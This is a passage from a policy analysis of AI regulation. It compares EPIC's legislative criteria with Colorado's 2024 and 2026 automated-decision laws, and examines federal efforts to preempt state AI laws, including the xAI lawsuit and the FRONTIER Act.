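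Under the **notice and human review** requirements, a person would learn about the system early enough to opt out and have a human decide instead, without being worse off for it. After the decision, the person would get an explanation specific enough to reveal wrong or missing data, and could correct the data and ask for a human to review the result. Williams would also bar "unexplainable" systems from consequential decisions. Interpreted strictly, this would exclude large language models from hiring and lending, because nobody can fully explain why such a model ranks one candidate above another.

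The **banned uses** include attribute recognition, social scoring, nonconsensual deepfakes and, as in EPIC's 2022 comments, emotion recognition and one-to-many facial recognition. A bill should also set up a way to ban other systems that don't work or are more likely than not to cause harm.

**Enforcement** would come through both private suits with statutory damages and government action, much as in Butler's later testimony. Regulators could order a company to delete an algorithm built with unauthorized content. Companies would get time to correct a violation only if they had found it themselves. The remaining criteria cover data security, retaliation and manipulative design.

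### Colorado's two laws

Colorado is a useful test of these criteria because it passed two laws on the subject in two years. Governor Jared Polis signed the first on May 17, 2024. He signed its replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year. Developers had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

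The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops all of those duties. It keeps notices, correction of data and human review, and applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

The criteria in the table are EPIC's, but the ratings are not, because the scorecard doesn't grade any bill.

| EPIC's criterion | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers simple tools as well as AI | Partly: only systems that infer how to produce an output | Mostly: computation on personal data that helps make a decision, with many exclusions |
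| Bans algorithmic discrimination outright | No: a duty of reasonable care | No: relies on existing discrimination law |
| Data minimization | No | No |
| Impact assessments and testing | Partly: yearly assessments, but no independent auditor | No |
| Notice and explanation | Mostly | Partly |
| Human review | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Banned uses | None | None |
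| Private lawsuits | No | No new right to sue |

Even Colorado's 2024 act falls well short of EPIC's model. Williams published the scorecard a month after Polis signed the act. She doesn't mention Colorado, but her sentence about a duty of care describes the act's central weakness.

The 2026 act does better on one criterion because its basic definition would include a fairly simple scoring formula. But it excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so it might not cover a score like FraudCaster's, which D.C. used on people receiving food assistance. The 2024 act would have covered anti-fraud software that was a substantial factor in denying someone a benefit.

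A landlord might reject a tenant because a screening company put someone else's eviction in her file. The 2024 act would have required the landlord to tell her the main reasons and the type and source of the data, and to let her correct the file and appeal. Under the 2026 act, she gets a description of the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days, but has to ask for the categories and sources of data. She has a right to correct the eviction record, but not the score itself, and a human will reconsider her case only if that is commercially reasonable. EPIC's rules would have let her choose a human decision from the start, and sue if the landlord refused.

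The 2026 act defines human review well. The reviewer must be trained, must be able to overrule the system, must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the software's answer. The act also leaves existing discrimination law in place, divides fault between developer and deployer, and voids contracts that would shift the cost of one company's own discrimination onto the other. A person who can prove discrimination can therefore still sue, and the new notices may help her discover that software was involved. The loss of the duty to assess systems for bias is more serious, because a single rejected applicant usually can't see a pattern across thousands of decisions.

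Public enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review rules, and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. This appears to fall short of the "adequate funding and staffing" that EPIC's scorecard calls for.

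### Why Colorado rewrote its law

The sponsors of the 2024 act presented it as setting "reasonable standards for transparency and accountability", in the words of Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024). Polis had doubts from the beginning and wrote to legislators that he was "concerned about the impact this law may have" on an industry important to the state, according to CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections*. He also urged them to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. Businesses objected mainly to the risk management and impact assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. Those parts of the act came closest to EPIC's demand for testing.

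Colorado legislators had been trying to revise the state's 2024 AI law ever since it passed, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. By the spring of 2026 they were also short of time. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that the 2024 act was due to take effect on June 30 and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a prime sponsor of the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement. The text of the new act gives reasoning only about notices. The legislature found that their content may need to vary by sector and left the details to the attorney general.

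Neither business nor advocacy groups were united on the rewrite. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the state's ACLU, a disability coalition and the Colorado Technology Association all supported the bill at a May 5 hearing, while Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. The summary does not give their reasons, but civil rights advocates may well have preferred a weaker law that would survive over a stronger one that a court had already blocked. It does not name EPIC as a witness.

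Business objections continued after the rewrite. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce on October 26, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to delay the rules' obligations until at least 12 months after it publishes the final version. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replied that the promise doesn't bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. He also pointed out that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. That complaint is reasonable, since critics have argued for two years that the law costs too much.

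### What federal guidance could do

EPIC took many of its ideas from federal documents that don't bind companies. Williams wrote that the scorecard "relied heavily" on leading frameworks, including the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The scorecard includes all five of the Blueprint's principles, which cover safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. NIST's voluntary framework, published in 2023, describes how organizations can identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems.

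Williams's additions show fairly clearly what EPIC found inadequate. The Blueprint says people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favor of a human where appropriate, but it gives them no way to enforce that. The scorecard turns such principles into legal duties, with damages for violations. It also replaces self-directed risk management with independent audits and a duty to stop using a system that fails one.

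President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had more force because it directed federal agencies to act. But a president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress, and Trump revoked this one on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed one of the standards supporting EPIC's complaint against OpenAI but did not affect Section 5.

A legislature can make guidance more durable by writing it into a statute. Colorado did this in 2024 by requiring a deployer's risk management program to be reasonable in light of NIST's framework or a comparable standard. The 2026 act does not require this.

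## The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws

While Colorado was rewriting its AI act, the federal government was trying to override that act and others like it. Butler has spent much of the past year arguing that the president and his agencies have no power to do this. Congress does have the power, and he wants it to build on strong state laws instead of replacing them with a weak federal one.

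The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing in a statute that states may not regulate some subject. A federal statute can also preempt a state law it doesn't mention, if a company can't obey both or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. This is called conflict preemption. A federal agency can preempt state law too, but only within the powers Congress gave it. Congress has passed no general statute on AI, so state AI laws have little federal law to conflict with.

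### Are federal privacy laws usually floors?

In his July 2025 Senate testimony, Butler said that in privacy and consumer protection law "federal ceiling preemption is an aberration". He listed nine statutes that he said all let states go further than federal law.

The Video Privacy Protection Act fits his description well. It overrides only state laws that require a disclosure the act forbids, so states can protect rental records as strictly as they choose.

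The Fair Credit Reporting Act is a much worse example. It covers tenant-screening reports as well as credit reports. Its general rule is the one Butler describes, but it has a long list of exceptions, most of which Congress added in 1996 and made permanent in 2003. They restrict state rules on what a report may contain, the duties of companies that supply the data, and the notice a person gets after a report leads to a rejection. Some older state laws are exempt. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the act overrode part of a California law on data sharing between affiliated financial companies, even though another statute on Butler's list, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, expressly allows stronger state rules on financial privacy.

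Butler also left out the 2003 federal spam law, which displaced most state rules on commercial email, including a stricter California law that was about to take effect. He is right that Congress usually sets floors, but it has also set ceilings on particular subjects, including one that covers the reports landlords use to reject tenants.

### The failed moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to new federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the budget bill. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a "clear rejection". House Majority Leader Steve Scalise then tried to put a version into the annual defense bill, but Butler wrote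 that the leaders drafting the bill, much of the Senate and prominent Republican governors did not support the idea.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In a reply published four days later, Butler read the order as an admission that the moratorium could not pass.

The order told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. States on the list would lose federal broadband program funds for purposes other than building networks. Butler argued that Commerce probably can't impose this condition on its own, because Cruz had needed a bill to do it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably already has. The answer depends on how much discretion the broadband statute gives Commerce, which Butler did not analyze. Commerce was supposed to publish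 its review of state laws by March 11, 2026, but had not done so by April 29, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Butler's objection is stronger here because Congress gave the commission authority over particular kinds of communications providers, and offering a model over the internet does not make an AI developer one of them. Broadband Breakfast did not list a commission rule in its late November 2026 review of the year's main attempts at preemption.

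A third instruction required the president's advisers to draft a national AI law for Congress. The White House published its framework on March 20, 2026, seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC replied the same day that the framework was "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework has no legal force. Butler had predicted that agreeing on uniform rules would be much harder than ordering someone to propose them, and Congress had not enacted any by late November.

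### The FTC's theory about truthful outputs

The order also directed the FTC to explain how its authority over unfair and deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". Butler answered that no such state laws exist and that the FTC's statute wouldn't preempt them if they did.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft treats laws such as Colorado's 2024 act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Colorado had already repealed that act by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

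The theory starts from the executive order's claim that Colorado's act would force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. If that were true, a company might have to choose between violating the state act and deceiving its customers.

But it is hard to see why a company would face that choice. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants from one neighborhood lower because past employees from there quit sooner. The vendor drops neighborhood from the model to avoid discriminating by race. The new rankings may predict quitting less well, but the vendor deceives nobody unless it advertises an accuracy the tool no longer has. It can obey both laws by describing the change honestly.

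In comments on July 31, EPIC told the FTC, "The FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law." This is too broad as a general claim, because a binding federal regulation can override a conflicting state law if Congress authorized the regulation. But a policy statement only explains how an agency reads its statute, so EPIC is probably right about the FTC's policy statement, which was still a proposal in late November. Even so, a company could cite a final version when asking a court to block a state law.

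### The Justice Department, xAI and Colorado

The order's most direct threat to states was an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, its members come from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and other offices, and it consults the White House AI adviser David Sacks.

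Butler wrote that the United States lacks "standing or a cause of action to challenge state laws currently on the books", meaning that it isn't entitled to bring such a suit. He predicted that the department would therefore join companies' lawsuits, as it had done in a dispute over California's emissions standards.

The prediction was correct. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, arguing that the 2024 act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) announced on April 24 that it was intervening on xAI's side. The department argued that the act discriminated by forcing companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups, and that it exempted programs meant to increase diversity.

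The case did not test Butler's claim about standing, because xAI had already brought the suit and the department did not have to show that it could have started one. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that Colorado did not oppose the intervention and that the judge allowed it the same day. The judge relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. Butler had also written that the department had no "special legal authority" in such cases, but it had at least a special right to join this one. That right doesn't oblige a judge to accept the department's arguments.

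The standing claim looks too strong if taken literally. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down parts of a state immigration law in a suit brought by the federal government. That case involved detailed federal immigration statutes, and AI has no equivalent. But the lack of a conflicting statute is mainly a reason the government would lose a preemption suit, not a reason it couldn't file one. Colorado is disputing a similar question in a case over its ban on large-capacity gun magazines. The state argues that the statute the Justice Department relies on is too narrow for the challenge, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Enforcing Colo. Magazine Ban Violates Civil Rights*.

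The department also did not argue preemption in the Colorado case, and Cooper and colleagues noted that its complaint does not mention effects on interstate commerce. If its equal protection argument succeeded, it would threaten similar anti-discrimination rules in every state, and Congress could not preserve them by passing a law that protects state authority.

No court has ruled on the Colorado act. On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' request. They had pointed out that legislators might replace the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks later, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024, so the lawsuit was at most one cause of the rewrite.

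The pause in enforcement may matter more than the intervention. It also covers the 2026 act, because it extends to any replacement enacted in the same session. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not pursue violations that occur before the court decides that request or within 14 days afterward. Cooper and colleagues described the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order's wording isn't limited to one company. As of mid-November, the docket showed no request for an injunction. The new act applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, so for some time companies may have duties that the state can't enforce. Butler was right that the department can't cancel a state law, but he didn't consider in his op-ed how much a company can gain from a case that never reaches a ruling.

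xAI has had less success elsewhere. A federal court refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed. In Minnesota it challenged a ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department backed xAI there too, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The judge denied an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* recounts. The ruling did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed that decision as well.

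Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that six months after the order, states were passing more AI laws, though narrower ones, on subjects such as children's use of chatbots and employers' use of AI. Levy attributes the retreat from broader bills to governors who thought them too burdensome for the industry, so federal pressure may not have been the main reason.

### How a privacy bill could override AI laws

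An act of Congress would avoid most of these legal problems, so Butler pays close attention to the wording of bills. In his December 2025 op-ed, he warned that the House versions of two children's online safety bills would block any state law that "relates to the provisions" of the bills. Nearly every rule for a technology company relates in some way to its data or product design, so he expected courts to strike down a wide range of state laws.

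The SECURE Data Act, a House privacy bill, uses similar language. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the Supreme Court has called such language "deliberately expansive". She attached a list of state laws that the bill might override, including laws on AI accountability and civil rights. Although the bill is about privacy, it could override a state rule on tenant scores because those scores use personal data.

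Courts might not go that far. In a 1995 case about employee benefits, the Supreme Court declined to read "relate to" literally because preemption would then have no limit. But states would face years of litigation before they knew which of their laws had survived.

Fitzgerald argued that the bill was worse than no federal privacy law. It would let companies collect data for any purpose they disclosed and sell sensitive data with consent. People could not sue under it, and regulators would have to give every violator 45 days to correct the violation. Maryland would lose its ban on selling sensitive data. Twelve states would lose rules that make companies honor a browser setting for opting out of data sales and targeted advertising.

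That argument is strong for people in Maryland, but less obviously so for people in the 28 states without a general privacy law, who would gain new rights to see, correct and delete their data. For them, Fitzgerald's case depends on what they would lose in exchange, including narrower state laws on children's safety and data security, and the chance of a better state law later. She also said at one point that the bill was weaker than the weakest state law and at another, more defensibly, that it was weaker than "nearly every one".

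Fitzgerald said EPIC had supported two earlier bipartisan privacy bills, despite disliking their preemption clauses, because their rules were largely stronger than existing state laws. One of the bills passed the full committee 53 to 2. EPIC seems willing to accept some loss of state authority if the federal rules are strong, but it believes the SECURE Data Act offers very little in return.

### The FRONTIER Act and a federal floor

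The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is much narrower. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors and control over what they buy.

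Most of EPIC's work on tenant screening and public benefits concerns deployers, so rules based on it would probably survive, unless courts read "developer" broadly enough to include a landlord who customizes a model. EPIC would lose more on rules for developers, because states could no longer add duties such as the yearly independent audits that the scorecard calls for.

Trahan calls instead for "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in place, in an explanation of the bill published on November 19, 2026. Democrats take over the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten along these lines.

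The two versions would treat a bill by Utah state representative Doug Fiefia differently. Under Fiefia's bill, AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public and notify the state of incidents, and whistleblowers on their staff would gain legal protection. The original FRONTIER Act would probably block the first two requirements if Utah adopted them as new obligations. Trahan's floor would allow them if they were stronger than the federal requirements.

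It can be hard to judge whether a state law is stronger than a federal one. For example, a state might require a report within a day but only for incidents that injure someone, while federal law allows two weeks but also covers near misses. Neither rule is clearly more protective. A federal floor therefore needs either someone to make the comparison or a clause that lets states add duties without a comparison of whole laws.

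### The case for one national rule

A developer usually sells the same model in every state and can't cheaply train a separate one for Colorado. If one state regulates model training or testing, its rule may in practice apply to the whole country, including people who can't vote in that state. This argument for preemption is strong for rules on developers but much weaker for rules on deployers, since a Denver landlord can follow Colorado's rules without affecting renters in Texas.

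Differing laws also cost money. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made this case on a December 1, 2026 panel with Butler and Fiefia. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. Large companies can hire lawyers to handle these differences, but a small one may leave a state. Outside the industry, Polis and Weiser had also warned that a "state-by-state patchwork" creates significant challenges for building a strong technology sector.

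Butler answered in his op-ed that there is "no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing laws". That does not address Schruers's complaint, which was about the cost of complying.

The best national security argument for preemption is that some risks are too large for a state to manage. Federal agencies can test a model against classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers, while Colorado has barely funded enforcement of its new AI act. The Justice Department made a weaker argument when it said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security", because it did not explain in its announcement how a rule about biased lending or hiring software does so.

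These arguments support a strict national law as much as a lenient one, but they don't justify blocking state laws while Congress decides what to enact, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

Fiefia, a Republican, would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give Congress the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division matches responsibility to expertise fairly well, but it leaves a gap if Congress claims a subject and then does little about it. Fiefia objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year limit on state action for a similar reason, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

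On the panel, Butler said "the role of Congress is to lead on this issue". He wanted Congress to find the strongest protections states have adopted and match them in federal law, with ordinary conflict preemption to settle direct clashes between state and federal law. He also questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

In his testimony the year before, he explained how this could satisfy businesses. If the federal floor is higher than current state laws, a company that meets it will meet those laws too, and states will have little reason to add more until technology changes. Fitzgerald supported this, saying existing federal floors had not led to a wave of state laws. But Butler also listed many subjects in his testimony on which states have passed privacy laws, including credit reporting, video rentals and wiretapping, all of which federal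 law also covers. A floor would probably reduce the differences between states but not eliminate them. Conflict preemption would not remove the rest, because it resolves conflicts between state and federal law, and much of what Schruers described is conflict between the laws of different states.
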